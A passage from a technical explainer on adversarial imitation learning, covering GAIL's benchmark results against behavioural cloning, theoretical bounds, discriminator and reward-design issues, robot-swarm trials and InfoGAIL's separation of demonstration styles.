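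Xu and colleagues add that their result does not make GAIL better overall. They gave GAIL and behavioural cloning three recordings for each of three simulated robots and varied the discount factor, which sets the effective horizon. Cloning fell behind as the horizon grew, but it was competitive when it had many recordings. They also used both methods to learn a simulator, treating the next state as the action to predict. On all three tasks, the simulator trained with GAIL's method estimated a policy's value more accurately than the one trained to predict single steps.

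### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk. For each task they trained an expert with TRPO on the true cost, then recorded its behaviour. They compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two versions of feature matching, one based on Abbeel and Ng's class of costs and the other on Syed and colleagues'. They used neural networks of the same size for all the policies, and trained GAIL and both versions of feature matching with the same amount of interaction with the simulator.

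GAIL almost always scored at least 0.7 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert. The table gives some of the raw scores, and higher is better. "Feature matching" is the version that uses Abbeel and Ng's costs.

| Task | Recordings | Random | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
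| Walker | 4 | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43 | −4 | −11 | – | −67 |
| Reacher | 18 | −43 | −4 | −5 | – | −8 |

GAIL's most impressive result was on the humanoid, where it matched the expert with every set of recordings, while cloning stayed below 60% of the expert's performance even with 240 recordings. On the one-legged Hopper, feature matching did as well as GAIL, and both came close to the expert on classic tasks such as pole balancing.

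On Reacher, however, where an arm has to touch a target, cloning beat GAIL. With four recordings, cloning came fairly close to the expert, while GAIL did worse than a random policy. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score from −67 to −32, still well behind cloning. Cloning may have done well because an arm has no balance to lose, so it can correct a slightly wrong movement later.

GAIL needed a lot of practice to achieve these results. On HalfCheetah, it learned from four recordings containing about 200 state-action pairs in total, but generated 25 million pairs of its own during training. On the humanoid, it generated 75 million. Ho and Ermon report that this was comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true cost. GAIL therefore needs few demonstrations, but is of little use where practice is slow or dangerous.

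GAIL's lead over cloning may be smaller than it looks. Cloning's score on Walker fell from 5,947 with 11 recordings to 1,264 with 18, much like the odd drop in Ghasemipour and colleagues' results, so better tuning might have helped cloning. In later tests on simulated robots, Swamy and colleagues found that cloning reached the expert's level once it had enough data. Their occupancy-matching method, AdRIL, needed far less data than cloning on HalfCheetah and beat GAIL on every task they tried.

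### When cloning is enough

The driving example held the slip rate at 0.001 as the run grew longer. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) argue in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the slip rate should instead fall, because longer recordings also contain more evidence about the expert. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and a candidate policy would depart from the expert somewhere in one run out of ten. Each recording then has a one-in-ten chance of exposing that policy, however many steps the run has.

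With |Π| candidate policies and n recordings, a policy that fits all the recordings is unlikely to depart from the expert in more than about log|Π|/n of its runs. If the total reward in a run lies between 0 and R, the loss is at most on the order of

R log|Π| / n.

The length of the run, T, appears only through R. When each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals T, so the loss grows in proportion to T. Researchers had thought only methods like DAgger could achieve this rate.

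This holds only if the class of candidate policies contains the expert, training uses the logarithmic loss (which scores the probability the policy gave to the recorded action), and one set of weights serves every step. If each step has a separate policy, longer recordings add no evidence about any one of them, and the quadratic growth returns. It can also return when the expert acts at random and every step earns a reward, although Foster and colleagues show that cloning avoids it if mistakes are recoverable.

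Experiments tested the prediction on a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards rescaled so that long and short runs were comparable. The gap between clone and expert did not grow with the length of the run. Simplified tests on text generation gave a similar but less clear result.

Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert during training, as methods like DAgger do, cannot improve on cloning without further assumptions about the policy class. GAIL practises without querying the expert, and the result doesn't show whether that practice is useful.

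With continuous actions, cloning can do much worse than the old quadratic bound. A policy that chooses among ten buttons can match the expert exactly, but one that sets a steering angle will almost always be slightly off, and each error affects the next state. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error in use can exceed the error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. For instance, an error that grows by 10% a step is nearly 14,000 times larger after 100 steps.

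The error can grow exponentially even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away. The recordings follow the expert's narrow path, so they may not contain enough information about how the expert would correct a small departure from it. The exponential growth result applies to policies that add simple noise to a smooth average action. More flexible policies may avoid such growth, but their error in use still shrinks more slowly than their error on the expert's data. If the system may be unstable, no method that works without interaction can avoid exponential growth.

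The simulated walker need not contradict this proof, even though its actions are continuous and cloning handled long runs well. The proof concerns the worst problems in a family, and a walker with a well-chosen network may not be one of them. Foster and colleagues' guarantee also assumes that the policy class contains the expert exactly, which is a strong assumption for a network that outputs joint torques.

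Interaction gives a learner another source of information, and Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, work out what it is worth. The best policy depends on a reward and on the dynamics. A clone has to learn the combined result from demonstrations, while a learner that practises can find out about the dynamics for itself and use the demonstrations only to narrow down the reward. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

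1. Run the current policy and add the results to the practice data.
2. Choose a reward that favours the expert over the policies tried so far.
3. Keep every model of the dynamics that fits the practice data well.
4. Pick the policy and model that together promise the highest value under that reward.

The algorithm needs on the order of σ² log|𝓡|/δ² demonstrations to come within a small distance δ of the expert, where |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards and σ² is the variance of the expert's total reward. Cloning needs on the order of σ² log|Π|/δ², where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. With a million candidate rewards and 10^60 candidate policies, the first logarithm is a tenth of the second, so practice would cut the demonstrations needed by about a factor of ten. Practice would not reduce the number needed if there were as many candidate rewards as policies.

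GAIL has no model of the dynamics and explores less systematically, so this guarantee doesn't carry over to it directly. Li and colleagues do, however, give a good account of where its advantage should come from. Cloning is the sensible choice when recordings are plentiful, mistakes are easy to undo and the network can represent the expert. GAIL makes more sense with few recordings and long runs of continuous control, provided that a simulator can supply millions of steps. (All these results assume that the environment stays the same after training.)

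### Keeping the discriminator in check

The bounds for GAIL assume a good discriminator, but a discriminator can be too exact or too coarse, just as a class of costs can. Xu and colleagues (2020) show that a discriminator network that can represent more functions needs more data to generalise to new state-action pairs.

They limited their discriminator with a gradient penalty, which discourages the output from changing steeply between similar state-action pairs. On simulated robots, a penalty weight of 0.1 or 1 worked better than 0 or 10. In theory, using fewer layers should also have helped, but it made no significant difference.

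Those settings don't suit every task. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025), Chirra, Teoh and colleagues tried five ways of training the discriminator on three simplified Atari games. They took their settings from *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a 2021 comparison of design choices across many tasks by Orsini and colleagues. On a scale where the expert scores 1, GAIL averaged 0.85 with no restriction on the discriminator, 0.73 with a gradient penalty, and 0.32 with spectral normalisation, which also limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change. GAIL's results therefore depend heavily on a setting that users have to find by trial and error, and it is hard to tell which trial went best without the true reward.

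Even when the discriminator is well regulated, the reward it gives the policy keeps changing during training. On HalfCheetah, Chirra and colleagues found that GAIL's policies remained more random than a policy trained on the true reward, and they attribute this to a noisier reward signal.

### Rewards that depend on staying alive

A less obvious problem comes from the sign of the reward. GAIL's cost of log D is equivalent to a reward of −log D. Some implementations use log(1−D) instead, and AIRL uses the sum of the two. All three reward the learner for looking like the expert, but they differ in the average reward per step.

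| Reward | D = 0.1 (looks like the expert) | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 (looks like the learner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log D | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| log(1−D) | −0.11 | −0.69 | −2.30 |
| log(1−D) − log D | 2.20 | 0 | −2.20 |

If every episode has the same length, adding a constant to the reward at each step doesn't change which policy is best. It matters when the learner's actions determine how long the episode lasts, because most programs count all reward after the end as zero. The reward −log D is always positive, so the learner gains by prolonging the episode, while log(1−D) is always negative, so the learner gains by ending it.

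Suppose the expert reaches a goal in 10 steps, which ends the episode. Ignoring discounting, a perfect imitator earns 10 × 0.69 = 6.9 under −log D. A learner that wanders for 100 steps, with D at 0.9 throughout, earns about 10.5. If the discriminator becomes more certain and D rises above about 0.93, finishing earns more than wandering for 100 steps, though the reward for wandering never falls below zero.

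The log(1−D) reward causes trouble in tasks that should go on for a long time. A robot that walks exactly like the expert for 100 steps gets a total reward of −69, while one that falls on the first step, ending the episode at D = 0.9, gets −2.3.

Kostrikov and colleagues drew attention to this bias in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018). One remedy is to treat the end of an episode as a state the agent stays in, and to have the discriminator learn a reward for that state too. Whether ending early raises or lowers the total reward then depends on what the expert did. Without such a correction, the sign of the reward gives the learner information about the task. On benchmarks where a fall ends the episode, −log D favours staying upright whether or not the walk resembles the expert's, so some of GAIL's success there may have little to do with imitation.

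AIRL's reward is zero at D = 0.5, but this only removes the bias once the learner matches the expert. In the training runs that Chirra and colleagues examined, most of the learner's pairs had D between 0.5 and about 0.73, where AIRL's reward is negative. They suspect this is why AIRL did poorly on the simplified Atari games, where an agent can accumulate less negative reward by losing quickly. On simulated robots, where they fixed every episode at 1,000 steps, AIRL did slightly better than GAIL.

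### Searching for a better reward

Chirra and colleagues went on to search for a better formula automatically. They started with four known reward formulas and asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to combine pairs of them into new ones. For each candidate they trained a policy on a simplified version of Space Invaders and measured the Wasserstein distance between its behaviour and the expert's. The best candidates became parents of the next generation. After 200 candidates and three hours, the winner was

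r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · [tanh(x) + 1],

where x is the logarithm of the expert's occupancy over the learner's, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). On the game used for the search, it cut the distance to the expert by 20% compared with GAIL. It also did better than the existing formulas on the other two games. On simulated robots it had the best average score, though AIRL's median was slightly higher.

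The new reward lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 0 for behaviour that is clearly unlike the expert's. In the training runs, an x near −2 indicated a roughly random policy. GAIL's reward at that point is still 0.13, about 18% of its value at x = 0, where learner and expert match. The new reward there is less than 1% of its own value at x = 0. Because it is never negative, it should still favour longer episodes to some extent, but aimless wandering would add almost no reward.

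The formula doesn't correspond to any f-divergence, so training with it isn't guaranteed to lead towards the expert's occupancy measure. It also beat GAIL's reward under only three of the five options for training the discriminator. A single fixed formula probably can't fix GAIL's instability, but the size of the gains suggests that researchers had paid too little attention to this part of the algorithm.

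### Starting from a clone

Later studies, including Orsini and colleagues', found that starting GAIL from a cloned policy instead of a random one hardly helped, because the policy quickly got worse when adversarial training began. Ho and Ermon had expected this to speed up learning significantly.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trace the problem to the reward network, which starts with random weights. Following its first rewards undoes what cloning achieved, even if the cloned policy is good. They therefore initialise the reward as well, using log π(a|s) from the cloned policy. The more likely an action is under that policy, the higher its initial reward.

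There is a good reason for choosing this quantity. If the expert is the softened optimiser of maximum causal entropy IRL, then in a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting,

log π_E(a|s) = r(s,a) − V(s) + E[V(s′)],

where V(s) is the expert's expected total from s onwards, including the bonus for randomness, at the current step. The right-hand side is the true reward plus the expected change in V. Over a whole run the changes cancel, apart from the value at the start, which is the same for every policy. The logarithm of the expert's policy therefore ranks policies exactly as the true reward does. For the small-world expert who goes left three times in four, it gives the familiar gap of 1.1 between the two routes.

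Xu and colleagues tested the idea on eight simulated control tasks. Initialising only the policy was about as fast as starting from scratch, and training was unstable on two tasks. Initialising both the policy and the reward made learning faster and steadier, and on four tasks it came close to the expert with far less practice than earlier methods. Their proof that this helps covers only problems small enough to list every state. The clone's predictions are also least reliable far from the expert's states, so practice still has to correct the initial reward.

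### A trial with robot swarms

Most of these experiments used recordings of artificial experts on standard benchmarks. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (Kraus and Kuckling, 2026) tested GAIL on groups of three small wheeled robots, with demonstrations from a human operator and from trained policies. Each robot sensed only its surroundings, but the discriminator scored the group as a whole, using the robots' actions and 23 numbers such as average speed, distance from the group's centre and time since a robot last visited each part of the arena.

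The robots did well on the simplest two of the six missions, standing still and moving at full speed. In the second, they outscored the human demonstration, in which robots drove straight until they hit something and then turned on the spot. The learners steered in curves and avoided stopping, which earned a higher score for speed but was a less faithful imitation.

Learners that were meant to move at a steady 0.1 metres per second kept stopping and starting, and did worse than the random policies they had started from. Kraus and Kuckling could not explain why. Robots that learned to gather in one place from a human operator's demonstrations mostly stood still. The operator had gathered the robots quickly and then left them there, so most of the recording showed stationary robots. Recordings from trained policies, in which the robots kept moving after they had gathered, worked much better.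 In the dispersal mission, the learners improved only slightly on random behaviour, and one policy appeared to have learned to gather instead.

The policies carried over to real robots fairly well, and observers could still recognise each type of behaviour. A safety system that stopped the robots from colliding lowered some scores but improved performance on the steady-speed mission.

Foraging was the hardest mission, and Kraus and Kuckling tried it only in simulation. The robots had to travel back and forth between two coloured patches of floor. The human demonstrations usually scored more than 150 points, while the learners moved around at random and picked up items by accident. They moved faster than before training, which made these accidents more frequent. Because the learners could not navigate between the patches, their visit counts never came close to those in the demonstrations,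 and the discriminator could easily tell the two apart. Small changes in behaviour did not change its output, so the policy had nothing to learn from.

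## How does InfoGAIL separate the styles mixed together in demonstrations?

GAIL's derivation assumes that one policy produced all the recordings. Human recordings often come from several people, and even one person may handle the same situation differently from day to day. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) extends GAIL to such recordings. It gives the policy an extra input, called a latent code, and trains the policy so that each value of the code produces a different style of behaviour. The method doesn't need the recordings to be labelled by style.

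### Why GAIL blends experts

Suppose the recordings from the small two-route world come from two drivers. One always goes left, the other always goes right, and each makes half the trips. Their combined occupancy at S is 0.5 for each route, the same as for a single driver who tosses a coin, so a coin-tossing policy matches the recordings perfectly. Mixing the two styles does no harm in this world, because every trip the learner makes is one that a driver also made.

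Blending matters more when a run contains several choices. If the driver changes from trip to trip, the action depends on who is driving as well as on the state, so the two drivers together are not a policy in the sense used so far. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that some ordinary policy, which depends only on the current state, still has the same occupancy measure. As before, dividing the occupancy of each state-action pair by the total for its state gives this policy. GAIL's measure of mismatch is zero for it, even though it makes a fresh choice in every state, which neither driver did.

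Laroche and colleagues stress that policies with the same occupancy can produce different runs. In their example, an agent in a single state either waits or leaves, and the expert waits a fixed number of times before leaving. If the expert waits twice and γ is 0.9, the occupancy is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for waiting and 0.81 for leaving. The policy that matches this occupancy leaves with probability 0.81/2.71, or about 0.30, at every step. It waits exactly twice in only 15% of runs and leaves immediately in 30%.

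The blend can be worse if the policy has a restricted form. The driving policies in *InfoGAIL* draw each action from a bell curve of fixed width, so they can steer between two good options, as the learner does in Ke and colleagues' tree example.

To separate the styles, InfoGAIL gives the policy a latent code c as an extra input, so the policy becomes π(a|s,c). At the start of each run, the program draws c, here 0 or 1 with equal probability, and holds it fixed until the run ends. But the policy can still ignore c, as four policies for the small world show.

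| Policy | Probability of left when c = 0 | Probability of left when c = 1 | Left overall | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the code | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leans slightly | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Leans strongly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Separates the routes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

All four have the same occupancy measure. The best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair in each case, so they score equally under GAIL's objective. They differ in how much a trip reveals about the code. The last column gives this amount in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

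### A term for revealing the code

Li and colleagues took their solution from image generation. In *InfoGAN*, Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) had found that a generator may leave an added code unused. They gave a generative adversarial network a code with ten possible values and trained it on handwritten digits. With standard training, the network's images carried little information about the code. When training also rewarded mutual information between the code and the images, that information quickly rose to about 2.30 nats, or log 10, the maximum for ten equally likely values.

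The mutual information between the code and a run τ is

I(c;τ) = H(c) − H(c|τ),

where H(c) is the uncertainty about the code beforehand and H(c|τ) is what remains after seeing the run. With two equally likely codes, H(c) is log 2, or 0.69. If the policy ignores the code, a trip leaves that uncertainty untouched and the mutual information is zero. If left always means 0 and right always means 1, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 0.69.

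In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) study learners that have no demonstrations, and write mutual information as the average KL divergence between the policy's behaviour under each code and its overall behaviour. Mutual information therefore measures how distinct the styles are, not whether any expert behaves that way. In InfoGAIL, resemblance to the experts has to come from the discriminator.

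Calculating H(c|τ) requires the true probability P(c|τ) of each code given a run, which is hard to obtain for a neural network policy. Chen and colleagues replace it with an estimate Q, itself a neural network. For any Q,

I(c;τ) = H(c) + E[log P(c|τ)]

= H(c) + E[log Q(c|τ)] + E[KL(P(·|τ)‖Q(·|τ))]

≥ H(c) + E[log Q(c|τ)].

The averages are over codes and the runs they produce. The last line follows because a KL divergence is never negative. Li and colleagues call this lower bound L_I(π,Q). It equals the mutual information when Q gives the true probabilities, and otherwise is lower by the average KL divergence between P and Q. For the policy that leans strongly, the true probability of c = 0 after a left turn is 0.9. If Q gives 0.7 instead, and also gives 0.7 for c = 1 after a right turn, the bound is 0.25 instead of 0.37. Training Q to predict the code tightens the bound, and training the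 policy to make the code easier to predict raises the mutual information itself.

The full objective is

min_{π,Q} max_D { E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_{π_E}[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λ₁ L_I(π,Q) − λ₂ H(π) }.

The first two terms and the entropy bonus come from GAIL, and λ₁ sets the weight of the information term. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) arrives at the same combination of terms.

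The entropy bonus conflicts with the information term. In the small world, a policy that ignores the code has entropy log 2 and information zero, while one that separates the routes has entropy zero and information log 2. The two add up to log 2 for all the symmetric policies in the table, so separating the routes improves the objective only if λ₁ is larger than λ₂. The conflict did not arise in the driving experiments because the policy there was a bell curve of fixed width, which has constant entropy.

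The proportions of the codes also matter, and Li and colleagues assume they are known before training. If the experts go left on three trips out of four but the two codes are equally likely, a learner that separates the routes completely goes left only half the time. It could match the experts by always going left under one code and going left half the time under the other, but then the information falls to 0.22. With a large λ₁, the objective therefore favours cleanly separated styles even when their proportions are wrong. Someone also has to choose the number of codes and, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note, pick a code whenever the trained policy is used.

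### From runs to single steps

Processing whole runs takes a lot of computation when each state includes an image, so Li and colleagues replace Q(c|τ) with Q(c|s,a), which predicts the code from one state-action pair. A pair drawn from a run cannot carry more information about the code than the run does, so this still gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the run.

Inferring the code from single state-action pairs is harder, however, than inferring it from a whole run. Two driving styles may be identical on a straight road and differ only at the bends. A network given the whole run could recognise the style from the bends alone, but Q(c|s,a) must also infer it from pairs on the straight, so training rewards the policy for behaving differently there under each code. The discriminator penalises this only if it changes the learner's overall mix of pairs. If both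 experts drift slightly to either side at random, the policy can drift left under one code and right under the other without changing that mix, and noise in the recordings would then look like part of a style.

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a code for each run and let the policy act with that code throughout.
2. Take equal numbers of pairs from the learner and the experts, and adjust the discriminator to tell them apart.
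3. Adjust Q to predict the code behind each of the learner's pairs.
4. Use TRPO to lower the policy's total cost, where each step costs log D(s,a) − λ₁ log Q(c|s,a), with the entropy bonus if λ₂ is positive.

The discriminator never receives the code, and Q never trains on the experts' recordings. InfoGAIL keeps one code for the whole run, whereas a later variant, *Directed-Info GAIL* (Sharma, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), lets the code change as the agent moves from one sub-task to the next.

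The styles can grow from a small random difference in how the policy treats the two codes. If the policy treated them identically, Q would have nothing to learn and every pair would get the same log Q, but random initial weights make an exact tie unlikely. Suppose the policy goes left with probability 0.52 under c = 0 and 0.48 under c = 1. Once Q has learned this, log Q for c = 0 is −0.65 after a left turn and −0.73 after a right turn. Going left now earns slightly more reward than going right under c = 0, and the reverse holds under c = 1. The next policy step widens the difference, and by the time the probabilities reach 0.9 and 0.1, the gap in log Q has grown from 0.08 to 2.2. Meanwhile, if the policy drifts towards the left under both codes, the discriminator reduces the reward for left turns. The initial difference determines which code ends up with which route, so the numbering of the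 codes is arbitrary.

### Changes for learning from images

Li and colleagues wanted the learner to drive from camera images, which contain 66,000 numbers each, compared with 376 for the state of GAIL's simulated humanoid. They extracted visual features with a network already trained to classify photographs, and initialised the policy with behavioural cloning. They also made three changes to the training procedure.

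First, Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a discriminator based on the Wasserstein distance, whose score for each state-action pair serves directly as the cost. They expected this to help with vanishing gradients and the tendency to lose some of the styles in the data. After each update, the program clips every discriminator weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, which limits how steeply the score can change. *InfoGAN* lets Q and the discriminator share most of their layers, but clipping would interfere with training Q, so InfoGAIL keeps the two networks separate.

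Second, a replay buffer stores earlier runs. The discriminator and Q train on samples from the buffer as well as the latest runs, which makes their updates less noisy.

The third change, reward augmentation, adds a reward that someone writes by hand. With all the changes, the objective is

min_{π,Q} max_D { E_π[D(s,a)] − E_{π_E}[D(s,a)] − λ₀ E_π[r(s)] − λ₁ L_I(π,Q) − λ₂ H(π) },

where r(s) might penalise a collision and λ₀ sets its weight. Li and colleagues argue that a full reward for driving is hard to write but a few constraints are easy. Their learner is therefore a hybrid. It imitates the experts, but it also practises ordinary reinforcement learning on a partial reward that the recordings did not supply.

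### Circles, bends and overtaking

In the first experiment, a point moved across a plane at constant speed, and the policy set its direction based on its last five positions. Three artificial experts each traced a different circle-like path, and the learner received their recordings without labels showing which expert produced each. Li and colleagues compared cloning, GAIL and InfoGAIL, giving all three the same network and a code with three values, so InfoGAIL differed from GAIL only in its information term. The cloned policy drifted away from the circles as its errors compounded. GAIL moved the point in circles, but its codes did not correspond to the three experts. InfoGAIL traced a different expert's path for each code.

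The driving experiments used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. In one task, a human driver took a bend on either the inside or the outside lane, and in the other, the driver overtook a car on the left or the right. Each task had 80 recordings of 100 frames and a code with two values. The policy received the camera image and ten other numbers, which gave the car's velocity, its damage and the last two actions. It also earned a constant hand-written reward for every step it stayed on the road without crashing. This reward deliberately creates the same incentive to survive that can distort GAIL's results by accident.

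Early in training, the car often crashed or left its lane, and the code made little difference. Later the paths separated, and with few exceptions each code produced one way of taking the bend or passing the other car. For the bend, Li and colleagues also tried a code halfway between the two, and the car took a path between the two lanes. That path is reasonable on a bend, but when overtaking, a path halfway between left and right would lead into the car in front.

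GAIL did not separate the two ways of overtaking, although it had the code as an input. Its objective somewhat favoured using the code here, because a bell curve of fixed width can produce firm steering in both directions from the same spot only if it depends on the code. Training evidently did not find this better match.

Li and colleagues ran Q on the human driver's recordings to test whether the codes matched the driver's own division. Q sorted almost all the state-action pairs from the bend correctly. The table gives the results for overtaking.

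| Method | Pairs assigned to the correct side |
|---|---|
| Chance | 50% |
| K-means clustering | 55.4% |
| Principal component analysis | 61.7% |
| InfoGAIL | 81.9% |
| Support vector machine | 85.8% |
| Convolutional network | 90.8% |

K-means, which groups similar pairs without labels, did barely better than chance. InfoGAIL came much closer to the convolutional network, a classifier that learned from labelled examples. This is a strong result for a network that had trained only on the learner's driving. But the two tasks were favourable, because each had two styles and Li and colleagues supplied the right number of codes. It is less clear whether codes stay meaningful in less tidy data.

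Ke and colleagues question whether a learner should try to recover every style. They expect this to be very slow when there are many styles, and argue that learning one good way round an obstacle is often enough. That seems right if the aim is to get past the obstacle, but a traffic simulation needs to reproduce the variety of drivers.

### How the car outdrove the human

The most quoted numbers in *InfoGAIL* come from a separate experiment, in which the car had to drive as far as possible among other traffic. A human provided 20 recordings of 500 frames each, driving as fast as possible without a collision. Li and colleagues removed their changes to the method one at a time.

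| Driver | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 701.83 |
| GAIL | 914.45 |
| InfoGAIL without the replay buffer | 1031.13 |
| InfoGAIL without reward augmentation | 1123.89 |
| InfoGAIL without the Wasserstein loss | 1177.72 |
| InfoGAIL with all three | 1226.68 |
| Human | 1203.51 |

None of these policies had a latent code, so the 34% improvement over GAIL is evidence for the three training changes, not for the separation of styles. The replay buffer contributed most, since removing it reduced the distance driven by nearly twice as much as removing the hand-written reward did.

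The complete system went about 2% further than the human, a small lead that could be partly luck. Imitation alone gives a learner no incentive to outperform its expert, and a perfect copy would have matched the human's distance of 1203.51. The extra incentive came from reward augmentation, which in this experiment rewarded the car for driving faster. Speed directly increases the distance covered before the run ends, which is what Li and colleagues measured. Without the added reward, the car fell 7% short of the human. It also fell 2% short without the Wasserstein loss, so the reward was not sufficient by itself.

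A hand-written reward brings back some of the difficulty that imitation was meant to avoid. In one trial, Li and colleagues set the reward for avoiding collisions too high. The car then did something no human driver had done, turning the wheel back and forth behind the vehicle in front so that friction would slow it sharply.

### The right frequencies in the wrong order

GAIL failed at overtaking. The car passed on the right, then swung suddenly to the left once it was ahead. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which receives one state-action pair at a time. The swing produced some of the pairs found in recordings of passing on the left, and the objective did not require the pairs to come from a coherent run. They suggest that discrete codes can alleviate the problem by making the policy learn separate trajectories.

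A world with two choices in succession shows how far that goes. The agent starts in a state where it can do A or B. Both lead to the same middle state, where it can do X or Y, and the episode ends. Half the experts do A then X, and the other half do B then Y. With γ at 0.9, their occupancies are 0.5 each for A and B and 0.45 each for X and Y. Three policies reproduce those numbers exactly:

| Policy | Runs when c = 0 | Runs when c = 1 | Mutual information | Divergence between its runs and the experts' |
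|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | AX, AY, BX or BY, equally often | The same | 0 | 0.22 |
| Faithful | AX | BY | 0.69 | 0 |
| Crossed | AY | BX | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The crossed policy does A and then Y when c = 0, and B and then X when c = 1. Each code occurs half the time and every run reaches the middle state, so all four occupancies are correct and the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5. Q can also identify the code from any single pair, because each action occurs under only one code. The information term is therefore at its maximum of log 2, even though no run of the crossed policy copies any expert.

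InfoGAIL's objective gives the faithful and crossed policies the same value. The entropy bonus does not separate them, since both are fully predictable once the code is known. Using Q(c|τ) instead of Q(c|s,a) doesn't help either, because Q is trained on the learner's runs, and AY identifies its code as well as AX would. To tell the policies apart, the objective would need to compare the learner's whole runs with the experts'.

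The last column of the table compares the two distributions of runs by their Jensen-Shannon divergence. Ke and colleagues prove that an f-divergence between state-action pairs can never exceed the same divergence between whole runs. A divergence of zero between pairs therefore doesn't limit the divergence between runs, which for the crossed policy is as large as possible. The crossed policy also does worse on this measure than the blended policy, half of whose runs copy an expert. Laroche and colleagues prove that a policy blended in this way can always produce every run the original mixture could. Adding the information term can replace the blended policy with the crossed one, none of whose runs copy an expert.

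The number of wrong ways to separate the experts grows with the number of choices they face. If two experts face k choices in a row, always choose differently, and pass through a shared state between one choice and the next, there are 2^(k−1) ways to divide their actions between two codes, not counting swaps of the codes. All of them maximise the objective. For ten choices there are 512, and only one assigns each expert's actions to a single code. Training won't necessarily pick among them at random, since some may be much easier for a neural network to learn, but the objective does not favour the correct one.

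If all the experts share one reward on states and actions, the crossed policy earns the same average reward as they do because it matches their occupancies. But styles often reflect different preferences. If one driver prefers A and X and another prefers B and Y, each code of the crossed policy gives either driver only half of what that driver likes.

The example depends on the middle state not recording the agent's first choice. If the state recorded whether the agent had done A or B, the discriminator would detect Y following A, which never happens in the recordings, and would penalise it. Adding history to the state is therefore a possible remedy, but it makes the state larger and leaves more pairs to match. The driving policy's input included the two previous actions, but these cover only a small part of an overtaking manoeuvre that lasts up to 100 frames.

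The physical separation between the styles probably helped more. A car that has passed on the right is in a different place from one that has passed on the left, and switching sides requires a sharp turn that is rare or absent in the recordings. The discriminator can penalise that turn, but GAIL's car made it anyway, so the penalty was not always enough. In InfoGAIL, swinging across under both codes would also make the codes harder for Q to tell apart. Li and colleagues' explanation of the swerve is sound, and their remedy can work where the styles stay physically apart. Their objective does not guarantee that the remedy will work once the styles meet in a common state, such as the same lane after overtaking.

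The accuracy test gives some evidence that crossing was not widespread. In the two-choice world, the crossed policy's Q would assign A to one code and X to the other, so it would split every expert's run evenly between the two codes and score 50%. InfoGAIL scored 81.9% on overtaking. Crossing can also be checked without labels, by running Q along a single expert's recording and seeing whether the inferred code switches each time the expert passes through a state that the styles share.

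## Are the discovered factors meaningful, and what do later variants add?

Li and colleagues call InfoGAIL interpretable in their paper's title, but only in a narrow sense. Training produces different behaviours for different values of the code c, and a person then has to name them. Someone runs the car with c = 0 and then with c = 1, watches what it does, and labels one code "passes on the left" and the other "passes on the right".

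Such a name does not explain how the network turns a camera image into a steering angle. *xGAIL* (2020) addresses this problem for GAIL policies that imitate taxi drivers looking for passengers. One procedure searches for the traffic pattern that most strongly triggers a given decision by the trained policy, and another hides random parts of the input to find out which of them a particular decision depends on. The results indicate which nearby traffic conditions lead the policy to choose a move. They apply to the driver only if the network bases its decisions on the same conditions as the driver, and a policy can copy a driver's choices accurately while relying on something else that happens to vary with them.

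Naming a code does not explain why the expert acts. One driver may pass on the left for the better view and another out of habit, and the same code covers both. An explanation would need something like a reward. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) groups recordings by the reward that would explain them. InfoGAIL and related methods attach codes only to behaviour, so the fair test for them is whether the codes match real differences in what the experts did.

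### Why the recordings do not settle the codes

The arbitrary numbering of the codes is harmless, because the observer can swap the names. How the codes divide the behaviour matters more. Suppose recordings of a dog contain slow trots, fast trots, slow canters and fast canters in equal numbers, and the code has two values. The code could separate trots from canters, separate slow from fast, or group slow trots with fast canters and fast trots with slow canters. All three divisions can reach the maximum mutual information of log 2 and reproduce the same overall visits, so InfoGAIL's objective doesn't favour any of them.

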